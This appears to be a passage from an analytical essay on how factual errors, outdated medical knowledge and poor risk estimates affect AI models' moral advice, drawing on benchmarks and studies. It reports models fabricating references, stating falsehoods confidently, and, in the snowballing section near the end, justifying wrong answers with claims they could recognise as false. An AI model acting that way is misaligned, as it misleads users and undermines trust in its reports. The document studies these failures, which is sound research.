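In results from late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, at 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its index was 46, so it must have answered about 22% incorrectly and declined the other 10%.

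Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. For Fable 5.1 that is 22 out of 32, or about 69%, although the model gives a false answer to only roughly one in five of all questions. Press reports that quote only the larger number make the model sound far less reliable than it is.

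The table adds results that Artificial Analysis published in March and April 2026. The last three columns are approximate because they are calculated from the company's rounded accuracy and index figures.

| Model | Right | Index | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (March) | 56% | 16 | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March) | 55% | 33 | 22% | 23% | 49% |
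| GPT-5.5 (April) | 57% | 20 | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (late 2026) | 68% | 46 | 22% | 10% | 69% |

The two Gemini models gave about the same number of correct answers, but the newer one gave just over half as many wrong answers because it declined to answer far more often. This is encouraging for the uncertainty view, at least on factual questions. Fable 5.1 gave the same share of wrong answers as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it answered more questions correctly and guessed more often when it didn't have the answer.

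A low hallucination rate can also be worthless if a model achieves it by declining to answer. In Artificial Analysis's September 2026 results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, presumably because it declines almost everything.

These rates don't transfer directly to moral advice. Many of the facts that matter in everyday dilemmas are easier than expert-level questions, and many chatbots can search the web. The scoring also tolerates more guessing than someone would want when deciding whether to accuse a colleague of fraud. The one-point penalty for a wrong answer corresponds to a threshold of *t* = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' formula, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

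### What the health audits measured

In an audit published in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues found that 49.6% of chatbot answers about health were "problematic", a figure that circulated widely in 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots in February 2025. HealthDay (2026) reported that two experts judged 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

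The raters called an answer "problematic" if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. They also looked at completeness and at whether an answer gave unscientific claims equal standing with scientific ones, so an answer could be rated problematic even if every sentence in it was true. The researchers wrote the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem.

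The chatbots are also old. They include ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022, and Grok 2, according to *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026), so the 49.6% is a poor estimate of how often a current chatbot misinforms an ordinary user. The chatbots stated nearly everything with confidence, which is a more useful finding for the uncertainty view. They refused two of the 250 questions, and both refusals came from Meta AI.

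Newer systems did better on ordinary patient questions about a wrist injury in *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*. Eight of 44 answers (18.2%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash produced four each, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity produced none. The assessors judged none of the 44 answers potentially harmful. The sample is small, with eleven questions per chatbot about one injury, but it illustrates that inaccurate answers can be much more common than potentially harmful ones.

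Language models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested three models on questions about a skin condition. The share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A premise with an invented reference may still be true, but the reference gives the reader a bad reason to trust it and wastes her time if she tries to check it.

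### Why superseded advice survives in a model

A model may repeat outdated advice because it learned that advice thoroughly from hundreds of pages that were correct when they were written, rather than because it is guessing.

The developers of OLMo 2, a language model, publish its training text. For *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched that text for the titles of reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the evidence on medical questions and often updates its conclusions. The titles of older reviews tended to appear more often. Older reviews have had longer to spread through news stories, websites and later papers, and those copies stay online after Cochrane publishes a new conclusion. Models memorise text better the more often it occurs, so they are likely to memorise the earlier conclusion better than the new one.

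Vladika and colleagues built a set of questions called MedRevQA from 16,501 Cochrane abstracts published from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o mini rewrote each review's objective as a question and labelled its conclusion as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. One question is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers called for better studies. By 2019 they thought the drugs might help, though the benefit could be small and had to be weighed against antibiotic resistance.

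Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and the labels of 512 had changed. These 512 make up a second set, MedChangeQA, whose labels two annotators checked by hand. Vladika and colleagues put the questions, without supporting documents, to eight models: GPT-4o, Mistral 24B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 13B, and two models with extra biomedical training, PMC-LLaMA 13B and BioMistral 7B. The share of answers that matched the outdated label ranged from 32.0% for OLMo 2 to 40.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Six of the eight models scored better against the outdated labels than against the current ones.

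This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A model that picked at random among the three labels would match the outdated one a third of the time. A cautious model that often answered "not enough information" could match it even more often, because that was the outdated label for 237 of the 512 questions (46%) and is the current label for only 160 (31%). Vladika and colleagues accept that their measure is imperfect, but they also read many of the models' explanations and found that reliance on old studies was the most common reason for a mistake.

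The pattern over time is more persuasive. On the full set, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Vladika and colleagues give 2023 as the training cutoff for all the models, so most of the reviews on which the models did badly could have been in their training data.

A second benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, separates outdated answers from other mistakes more cleanly. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used language models to find successive versions of clinical guidelines, extract the recommendations that had changed, and write a multiple-choice question about each change. Each of the 721 questions offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations that appear in neither version, and "I don't know".

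Guan and colleagues tested four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B) and ten open models of 3 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, MedGemma and OLMo families. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the other two wrong options a combined 2.9%. If its errors had been random guesses, those two options together should have received about twice as many answers as the outdated one, but they received about a fifth as many. The smaller models chose outdated advice more often, up to 27.1% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B.

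GPT-4o picked outdated advice least often, at 7.6%, but it also answered "I don't know" to 36.7% of the questions. When the models chose a recommendation, GPT-5 chose the current one about 80% of the time and GPT-4o about 83%. GPT-5 gave many more correct answers than GPT-4o and about twice as many wrong ones.

Guan and colleagues also found that accuracy fell gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff, which fits Vladika and colleagues' explanation. But when Guan and colleagues named the year of the earlier guideline and asked what it had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidance. This complicates the explanation, because models should be good at recalling old advice if it simply outweighed the new.

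A further test suggests that models don't reliably link facts to the dates when they applied. Guan and colleagues took questions with exactly two guideline versions and asked models whether each recommendation was in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that had learned the dates correctly would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the change. GPT-5 did so for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-4.1 for 1.8%. The three smaller models in this test never did. A model that has learned both recommendations, but not when each applied, may produce either one.

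Many moral questions are about past actions, so missing dates matter a good deal. Whether a doctor acted badly in 2019 depends largely on the guidance she had at the time. A model might condemn her for not following advice issued later, or excuse her for following advice that was already out of date.

None of the models Guan and colleagues tested is among the strongest of late 2026. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, tested somewhat newer ones on 1,992 cancer cases, asking them to state how far the disease had advanced under the current classification rules. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were right in 65% to 67% of cases. Some of their mistakes may come from using old rules and others from misreading the case, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate the two. A model's answer from memory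 also doesn't show how it would answer if given new guidance. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) compares models' answers with and without that guidance.

### A withdrawn drug and a charge against a doctor

Gilead sells the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan as Trodelvy. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it accelerated approval for some patients with urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. Their cancer had spread or advanced locally, and they had already received platinum chemotherapy and an immunotherapy drug. The FDA based the approval on a study that measured how often tumours shrank but had no comparison group. The approval would last only if a larger trial confirmed a benefit.

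The larger trial compared the drug with standard chemotherapy. *Overcoming resistance in advanced urothelial carcinoma* reports that tumours responded in 23% of patients on the drug and 14% on chemotherapy, but that patients on the drug did not live significantly longer. More of them died with neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. Gilead (2024) announced in October that it would withdraw the US approval for this cancer.

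European guidance changed too. Huang and colleagues report that the European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering the drug for such patients. In *European Association of Urology Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer*, Van Der Heijden, Bruins and colleagues list the removal of that recommendation among the changes for 2025, citing the withdrawal of US approval.

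Huang and colleagues use the drug as an example of how a model with outdated knowledge might recommend a toxic treatment and defend it persuasively. They don't report that any model has done this. The moral step below is also an illustration, and no study has recorded a model taking it.

Suppose that a man in Europe has this cancer in 2026, and that it has progressed after both earlier treatments. His oncologist never mentions sacituzumab govitecan, and he asks a language model whether she has wronged him. Suppose also that the model applies the principle that a doctor wrongs a seriously ill patient if, without good reason, she fails to discuss a treatment that current guidelines recommend considering. A model that has learned the 2024 guideline would conclude that she wronged him, because that guideline recommends considering the drug and she gave no reason for leaving it out. Under the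 2025 guideline, the same principle does not support that conclusion, so the outdated fact is a decisive error.

An insurer that refuses to pay for the drug could face the same false charge, under the principle that insurers owe patients whatever treatment current guidelines recommend. The error could also lead the man to distrust a careful doctor, or to spend time and money pursuing a drug that, by Gilead's figures, caused severe neutropenia in 49% of the patients who took it.

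The error might not be decisive under another principle, such as that doctors must tell patients about any drug that shrinks tumours more often than the usual treatment. The trial result of 23% against 14% would then support the man's complaint whatever the guideline recommends.

The right judgment also depends on the date and the disease. If the consultation took place in early 2024, the oncologist did pass over an option in the guideline of the time, and a model that applied the 2025 version would excuse her too readily. Gilead's announcement also left the drug's approvals for certain breast cancers in place. A model that had learned only that the company "withdrew" the drug might wrongly excuse a doctor who failed to mention it to an eligible breast cancer patient. So replacing an outdated sentence with a newer but vaguer one could just move the error to a different group of patients.

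### Errors about rules and errors of moral reasoning

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, asked models directly for ethical advice. They used a language model to write 986 questions, 906 of them open-ended, about 168 articles from Chinese regulations on assisted reproduction. Between July and September 2025 they put the questions to eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1.

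An automatic scorer checked each open-ended answer for statements that were factually incorrect or contrary to the regulations, and for unsafe guidance, meaning advice that encouraged illegal or unsafe behaviour or left out a necessary warning. The share of answers with either fault ranged from 3.75% for the large DeepSeek-R1 to 29.91% for the small one, with GPT-4 Turbo at 16.00%. The scorer was wrong about one time in ten, so small differences between the best models mean little.

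Across all eight models, 589 of 7,248 answers (8.1%) had faults about facts or regulations, and 396 (5.5%) had faults of guidance. The published counts don't show how often a false belief about the rules produced bad advice. For every model, the two counts add up exactly to the number of faulty answers, so the scorer never marked an answer for both. It is unlikely that no false statement about the law came with bad advice based on it, so the scorer probably recorded only one fault per answer.

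The first category also includes more than factual errors. When a model defends a practice that is forbidden in China but lawful elsewhere, its answer may rest on a mistake about Chinese law or on a moral judgment that conflicts with that law. Xu and colleagues note that foreign models may have been trained on less of the Chinese regulations.

The 80 multiple-choice questions test knowledge of the rules more directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 71.25% fully correct, and the small DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with 22.5%. Two questions tested the same rule, that sperm from one donor may be used to impregnate at most five women, and several models answered them inconsistently. So whether a model starts from the right premise can depend on how the question is asked.

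Models sometimes didn't use rules they had learned. GPT-4 Turbo cited a relevant law, regulation or ethical principle in only 7 of the 761 answers that had neither kind of fault, which were the only answers the scorer checked for citations. Yet Xu and colleagues found that models could recite specific regulations accurately when asked. This is a problem for the simplest version of the information view, that the model only lacks the fact.

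Xu and colleagues treat some other mistakes as failures of moral reasoning. In one case, an infertile couple wanted to use sperm from the wife's brother, and a leading model encouraged the plan without noticing that the child's genetic parents would be siblings. In another case, models had to identify which of several procedures are explicitly prohibited. Some picked transplanting a monkey zygote into a human uterus but not fusing a horse egg with human sperm, though Xu and colleagues consider the fusion more objectionable.

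Neither example is clearly a moral error. If the model confused the wife's brother with the husband's, it made a factual mistake, and its approval might follow sensibly from that. Answering the question about prohibited procedures requires knowing what the regulations contain, and regulators don't always list every practice worse than the ones they ban. To tell factual errors from moral ones, Xu and colleagues would have needed to state the family relationship or the rule and ask again. If the model still approved of the brother as a donor after being told that he and the mother share parents, ignorance of the facts would no longer explain its approval.

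### From error rates to wrong verdicts

Error rates can't show how many of the errors are decisive. The missing fraction makes a large difference. Suppose that a verdict rests on three facts, and that a model gets each of them wrong 22% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one premise is false is

1 − 0.78³ = 53%.

If one error in ten is decisive, each premise has a 2.2% chance of containing a decisive error, and the argument has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.978³) of containing at least one. If half of the errors are decisive, those chances rise to 11% and about 30% (1 − 0.89³). The same error rate could therefore make factual errors an occasional problem in moral advice or one of its main defects, depending on what share of them is decisive.

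The fraction may differ between a benchmark and real use. People probably ask for moral advice more often when a case is close, and in a close case a small error is more likely to change the verdict. But many verdicts rest on facts the user supplies, such as what a friend promised, which the model doesn't have to recall.

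## How well models estimate risks, base rates and consequences

Moral reasoning often depends on numbers that aren't written down anywhere, such as the probability that a particular patient will hurt someone, or how long a frail man will live if his daughter moves him into a care home. A model has to infer these numbers from related facts, for example how often similar patients have been violent. It can recall all the related facts correctly and still combine them badly, so its record on factual questions is a poor guide to how accurate its estimates are.

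Nearly every estimate is off by some amount, whereas an answer about a statute is usually either right or wrong. The harm from a wrong estimate depends on how far off it is and in which direction.

### Estimates made from memory

It is hard to test how well a model estimates, because it may have seen the answers in training. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using averages that probably nobody had published. They were calculated from Glassdoor job postings, PitchBook data on company finances, and NHANES, a US government health survey. Each average covers only the cases that met up to three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the mean weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression, and have cholesterol above a given level. This produced 178 statistics, with 43 about jobs, 61 about finance and 74 about health.

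The models had no documents or search engine. Each gave its estimate as a probability distribution, which combines a best guess with a measure of how far off it might be. For example, a model might put a group's mean weight at 90 kg with a standard deviation of 3 kg. Renda and colleagues compared the best guess with an estimate from a small random sample, such as the average weight of five people from that group. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than samples of various sizes.

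| Cases in the sample | Jobs | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.0% | 50.8% | 74.3% |
| 10 | 21.7% | 50.8% | 59.5% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| 30 | 8.7% | 50.8% | 37.8% |

On health, the model's estimates were usually better than those from measuring five people but worse than those from measuring twenty. On jobs, even a sample of five postings usually gave better estimates than the model. The finance results hardly change with sample size, perhaps because a few enormous companies dominate the averages, so even thirty random firms give a poor estimate.

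These percentages make the models look better than their average errors do. Averaged over all the statistics in a domain, most models' errors were no smaller than those of a five-case sample, and some were significantly larger. A model can win most of the comparisons and still have a larger average error if its few losses are very bad. Suppose, in a constructed example, that ten risks have to be estimated, and that a small sample is off by 10 percentage points on each. A model is off by only 5 points on seven of them but by 60 points on the other three. The model wins 70% of the comparisons, but its average error is

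(7 × 5 + 3 × 60) / 10 = 21.5 points,

more than twice that of the sample.

All the models also tended to overestimate. The true value fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions more often than the 25% expected if the distributions were accurate. The quantities were things like salaries, company funding and cholesterol, so this doesn't show that models exaggerate dangers.

The models' stated uncertainty was only partly useful. In health, a model's errors tended to be larger when its distributions were wider, but this was not reliably true for jobs or finance. In finance, even for the best models, the range had to extend about three standard deviations either side of the best guess to include 80% of the true values, compared with about 1.3 for a well-calibrated bell curve. Renda and colleagues varied the prompt, the way they asked for the distribution, and the amount of reasoning, but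 none of these changes made much difference.

The newest models tested, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, date from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to the models people use in late 2026.

A model's rough estimate can still be useful when some data is available. Renda and colleagues used Bayes' rule to update o4-mini's distributions with the small samples. With five cases, the combined estimate beat the sample alone in about 70% of comparisons in all three domains. With thirty cases, including the model's distributions barely helped the health estimates (50.4% of comparisons) but improved the finance estimates 81.6% of the time.

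### Estimates made from supplied figures

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, gave models far more information. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with five copies of a language model, each told to take on a different professional background. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and three open-weight models.

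One test with known answers used three cybersecurity benchmarks, BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, which record how often AI agents succeed at tasks such as finding or exploiting software flaws. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated a withheld success rate from the remaining rates and descriptions of the agents and tasks. Their estimates were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates would have been off by 12.3 to 20.0 points.

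The calibration errors were smaller still, at 1.6 to 4.1 points. To calculate them, Lorenz and Fritz grouped the predictions by size and compared the average prediction in each group with the average result. If a panel predicts 30% for two agents whose real rates are 24% and 36%, it misses both by 6 points, but its calibration error is zero. The average miss is therefore more useful to someone who needs an estimate for a single decision.

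Each panelist also gave a plausibility range. These ranges did much worse, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals, but most people would read "between 25% and 35%" that way. If the decision threshold is 20%, the decision seems clear because the whole range is above it, even though the true value falls outside such ranges at least one time in five.

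To find out what the estimates depended on, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the test with information removed. When the panels were given only numbers, without the names of the agents or the benchmark, the correlation between their estimates and the true rates was −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. (A correlation of 1 means that estimates and true values rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.) A panel that guesses near the average of the remaining agents would be expected to produce negative correlations, because removing a strong agent lowers that average. With all the information restored, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92.

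Most of the improvement came from including the agents' names, and the description of the benchmark alone added very little. The table of numbers wasn't enough without labels identifying the rows, and the models presumably drew some information about each agent from their training data. The missing results themselves are unlikely to have been in that data, because BountyBench and CyberGym came out after the training cutoffs of both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

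This experiment is better evidence for the value of supplied data than a comparison with OpenEstimate would be, because OpenEstimate used different models and asked about different things. Data on similar cases lets a model judge where a new case falls among known ones instead of making an open-ended guess. The data helps less when the new case falls outside the known range. On CyberGym, the largest deviation from perfect calibration came when the missing agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A clinician who wants a model to estimate a patient's risk should probably give it her clinic's figures and say which patients they describe, but she should be warier of the estimate if her patient is unlike all of them.

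Models can also misread a question about the data they are given. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a study in which human experts had estimated how AI would change ransomware attacks, where criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. One question asked for the size of the ransom but did not make clear whether to include victims who pay nothing. In both panels, four of the five panelists wrongly included them, starting from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks. When Lorenz and Fritz asked explicitly for the amount paid by victims who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

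Estimates of distant consequences are much harder to check. In a third comparison, the panels estimated how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea, following a 2019 study of human experts. For 2050, under high warming, both panels estimated a rise of about 65 mm, compared with the human experts' 120 mm. For 2300, the two panels' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Nobody yet knows which estimate is closest, so a moral argument about what people owe later generations could start from quite different consequences depending on which model supplied the estimate.

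Agreement within a panel is weak evidence that an estimate is right. In the ransomware study, the average difference between panelists running on the same model fell from 2.4 points to 0.5 after they read the summary. The difference between the same persona on two different models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4. Someone who wants a second opinion should therefore ask a different model rather than the same one in a different role.

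### Exaggerated risks and neglected base rates

A model that makes random errors will overestimate some risks and underestimate others. A consistent bias is more troubling because it skews the advice given to many people in the same direction.

In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models for such biases with questionnaires that psychologists use on people. In one, respondents rate how risky various activities are and how likely they would be to do them. The models rated moral risks and risks to health and safety far higher than people do, but their answers about what they would do themselves often showed less concern about the same risks than people's answers did.

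This is weak evidence that models overestimate danger. The answers are ratings on a scale, with no true value to compare them with. People may also underrate some health risks, in which case the more cautious answer could be the more accurate one. It is also unclear what a language model's answer about its own chances of taking up an extreme sport measures. To learn whether models exaggerate danger, researchers would have to ask them for probabilities of harm and compare these with accident and disease statistics.

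GPT-4o, GPT-4, DeepSeek v2.5 and two large Qwen models were much less prone than people to most of the decision biases in the test, but "causal base-rate neglect" was one of two exceptions. Questions about this bias usually give statistics about many cases and a striking story about one that points the other way, such as a friend's terrible experience with a make of car that rarely breaks down. These questions require no calculation, so a model might correctly answer a textbook question about test results and still give too much weight to one alarming remark by a patient.

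These models are all much less capable than those of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the models' training data may have included similar questionnaires, which would make the models look more rational than they are. Their failure on base rates is more notable given this possible advantage.

### Two charities and Simpson's paradox

In one early test, models had to interpret statistics to answer a question about what someone should do. In early 2024, Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, 2024) gave ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot a story about a mayor deciding whether to keep funding two charities. Volunteers from the charities visit isolated people and talk to them, to help them feel that society respects their dignity. Charity A visits mostly old people and Charity B visits young people. A survey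 asked people in both age groups, visited and not, whether they felt respected.

| | Visited: felt respected | Not visited: felt respected |
|---|---|---|
| Old people (Charity A) | 3,900 of 4,500 (86.7%) | 300 of 500 (60.0%) |
| Young people (Charity B) | 500 of 500 (100%) | 4,400 of 4,500 (97.8%) |
| Everyone | 4,400 of 5,000 (88.0%) | 4,700 of 5,000 (94.0%) |

In each age group, the people who had visits were more likely to feel respected, but in the bottom row, which combines the age groups, they were less likely to. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

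It happens because the two columns contain different mixtures of people. Nine in ten of the visited people are old, and nine in ten of the others are young. Old people in this town feel less respected whether or not anyone visits them, so the "visited" column has a low total mainly because it is full of old people:

Visited: 0.9 × 86.7% + 0.1 × 100% = 88%

Not visited: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 97.8% = 94%

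A fairer comparison would have equal numbers of old and young people in both groups. Then 93.3% of visited people would feel respected, compared with 78.9% of those not visited. Khamassi and colleagues took their percentages from an example about Covid-19, in which vaccinated people had a higher death rate overall because they were older, but a lower one within each age group.

According to Khamassi and colleagues, all three chatbots wrongly treated the bottom row as evidence about the charities' effect. ChatGPT also called the difference for Charity A less significant than expected, although 26.7 points is far too large a difference to be due to chance. Khamassi and colleagues seem a little harsh on Copilot, which calculated the percentages for each age group correctly, apart from rounding, and based its positive conclusion mostly on the old people. However, it described the overall difference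 only as smaller, when it is actually in the opposite direction.

In the story, 12% of visited people and 6% of the others did *not* feel respected. Gemini read these as the shares who did, and concluded that the visits were working. The age-group figures support that conclusion, but Gemini reached it only because two mistakes cancelled out. It misread the percentages, and it relied on the totals instead of the age groups. If someone had corrected only the first mistake, Gemini would have had to conclude that the visits made people feel less respected.

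Despite the misreadings, ChatGPT and Copilot both leaned towards keeping the charities' subsidies, which the age-group figures also support. Khamassi and colleagues suspect that the chatbots' positive language about charities reflects a widely shared opinion in the training text. If so, the chatbots might have recommended the subsidies whatever the survey found, as the verdict-first view would predict. But a chatbot that reasoned well from the figures could have given the same advice, so this test can't show whether the advice came from the figures or from that opinion.

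The error would have changed the mayor's decision if he had followed a stricter principle, such as funding a charity only if its visits make people more likely to feel respected. He would have cut the money based on the totals, although the age-group figures support keeping it. Even the age-group figures don't prove that the visits caused the difference, because the people the volunteers didn't reach may differ in other ways.

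A handful of answers from chatbots of early 2024 is little evidence of how current models handle such tables. The case is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still a good example of how a correct table can lead to a false premise.

### When an error changes the verdict

An error in an estimate is decisive when the decision threshold lies between the estimate and the truth. If *p* is the true risk, *e* the estimate and *t* the threshold, this means that either

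*p* < *t* < *e* or *e* < *t* < *p*.

In the first case the model recommends acting on a risk too small to justify action, and in the second it fails to recommend acting on a risk large enough to justify it. This is why the 90% estimate was decisive in the clinician's case and the 15% estimate was not.

The rule also shows that a model's average error is a better guide to its moral reliability than how often it comes closer to the truth than another source. Suppose that people bring a model many decisions, and that their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and are unrelated to the risks or the estimates. The chance that a threshold falls between an estimate and the truth then equals the size of the error. An error of 6 points produces a wrong verdict 6% of the time, so over many decisions the share of wrong verdicts equals the average error. In the constructed example of ten risks,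 the model would give wrong verdicts 21.5% of the time and the small sample only 10%, even though the model was closer to the truth on seven of the ten.

At the accuracy that Lorenz and Fritz measured, roughly one verdict in twenty would be wrong if thresholds were spread evenly. In real life they aren't, and for serious harms they can be very low. If an injury counts for 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, and breaking a confidence still counts for 20, then breaking the confidence is justified once the risk of injury exceeds 2%. A model that estimates a 1% risk at 6% is off by only 5 points but gets the verdict wrong. An average error of five points is good for predicting how often an agent solves security tasks, but it makes a model's estimates nearly useless for judging whether a rare catastrophe is likely enough to act on.

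The same holds for consequences measured in money or years of life. Suppose a hospital's board decides that it may take $300,000 from patient care to improve computer security only if a ransom payment would exceed that amount. The board could not make the transfer if it relied on the $165,000 figure that most of the panelists started from, but it could if it relied on the $550,000 figure in the briefing.

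The direction of an error also matters. If a model consistently exaggerates health risks, nearly all the errors that change its verdicts will lead it to recommend warning, forbidding or intervening when this goes against the user's own principle. Better estimates would correct these verdicts, provided the model uses those estimates.

### When the estimate has no bearing on the verdict

Under some moral principles, a factual error cannot change the conclusion. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes two patients who need the same kidney. They are alike except that Patient B smoked, drank heavily or abused drugs, which can lead to kidney failure. Hosseini and colleagues gave the case to twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study. They ran seven of the models both with and without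 extended reasoning, which made nineteen versions in all.

The models and the people gave similar ratings of Patient B's responsibility on a five-point scale. Both averaged about 4.4 for the harmful behaviour. For the disease, the models averaged 3.76 and the people 3.94. But when deciding who should get the kidney, 67.6% of the people gave it to Patient A, while the models opted for a random draw in 82.6% of trials.

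Different predictions about the patients can't explain this, because the case stated that Patient B had stopped the behaviour, was unlikely to relapse, and could expect to recover as well and live as long as Patient A. The models appear to have applied a different principle from the one people used. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 5.6 to the statement that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behaviour, while people gave it 3.9.

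In one version, the patients needed a new hip because of osteoarthritis, which smoking hadn't caused, though it could make recovery harder. The models' ratings reflected this, putting Patient B's responsibility for his disease at 1.75 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for kidney failure and 3.63 for lung cancer. If blame for the disease had driven their choices, they should have chosen Patient A least often in the hip cases. Instead, they chose Patient A in 23.3% of the hip cases, 16.0% of the kidney cases and 11.9% of the lung cancer cases. However, these differences weren't statistically significant, and a few models accounted for the high hip figure.

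The models' allocations did depend on one fact, whether Patient B knew that the behaviour was dangerous. The models chose Patient A in 24.2% of trials when Patient B had known, but in only 7.5% when Patient B could not easily have known. People's answers barely changed. Even so, most of the models would have decided at random in either case.

Suppose a model wrongly attributes Patient B's kidney failure to drinking, when the real cause was an inherited disease. This error could keep Patient B from getting the kidney if the model applies the principle that people should have lower priority for treatment of illnesses they brought on themselves. It makes no difference under the principle that the models mostly applied. Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that either principle is right, and they point out that there is no consensus that past behaviour should affect who gets treatment.

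The models' preference for chance was also less firm than the 82.6% figure suggests. In the main experiment, each model answered a series of similar cases in one conversation. When Hosseini and colleagues put each question in a fresh conversation, the share of random choices fell to 64%, even though the patients were the same.

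## Whether the verdict depends on the facts the model states

In the kidney case, the models mostly applied a principle under which the cause of the illness didn't matter. A verdict that doesn't depend on a fact is more worrying when the principle makes that fact relevant. If a model states that the risk is 90% and then advises the clinician to warn, its advice may not depend on the 90% figure.

### The forward and backward routes

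A language model writes an answer a small piece at a time, and its input for each piece includes what it has already written. A false claim and a wrong verdict can therefore end up in the same answer in two ways. On the *forward route*, the model writes the false claim first and derives the verdict from it. On the *backward route*, the verdict is already determined, and the model writes a false claim that fits it. The information and uncertainty views assume that the forward route is the usual one, while the verdict-first view assumes that the backward route is.

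In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied how one early mistake leads to others. They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer, followed by an explanation containing at least one false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. After giving a wrong answer, then, the models often supported it with claims they could identify as false, which Zhang and colleagues called "hallucination snowballing".

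In these snowballing experiments, the model gave a wrong answer first and then stated false facts to justify it. If the answer had been a moral verdict, this would have been the backward route, even though an early error caused later ones, as in the forward route. Both routes depend on the model's tendency to stay consistent with the text so far.

The models of early 2023 are long out of date, but the tendency has outlived them. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures it in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, by dividing one probability by another:

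P(next claim is unsupported, given that this one is unsupported) / P(next claim is unsupported, given that this one is supported).

The ratio measures how much errors cluster, and it would be 1 if they fell at random. It rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85, although a larger model can have a higher ratio and still make fewer errors. Some of this clustering occurs because a model that lacks information about a topic will make one error after another without any of them causing the next. Among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the ratios were lower, between 1.08 and 1.71. Even those could partly reflect topics on which a model has only partial information.

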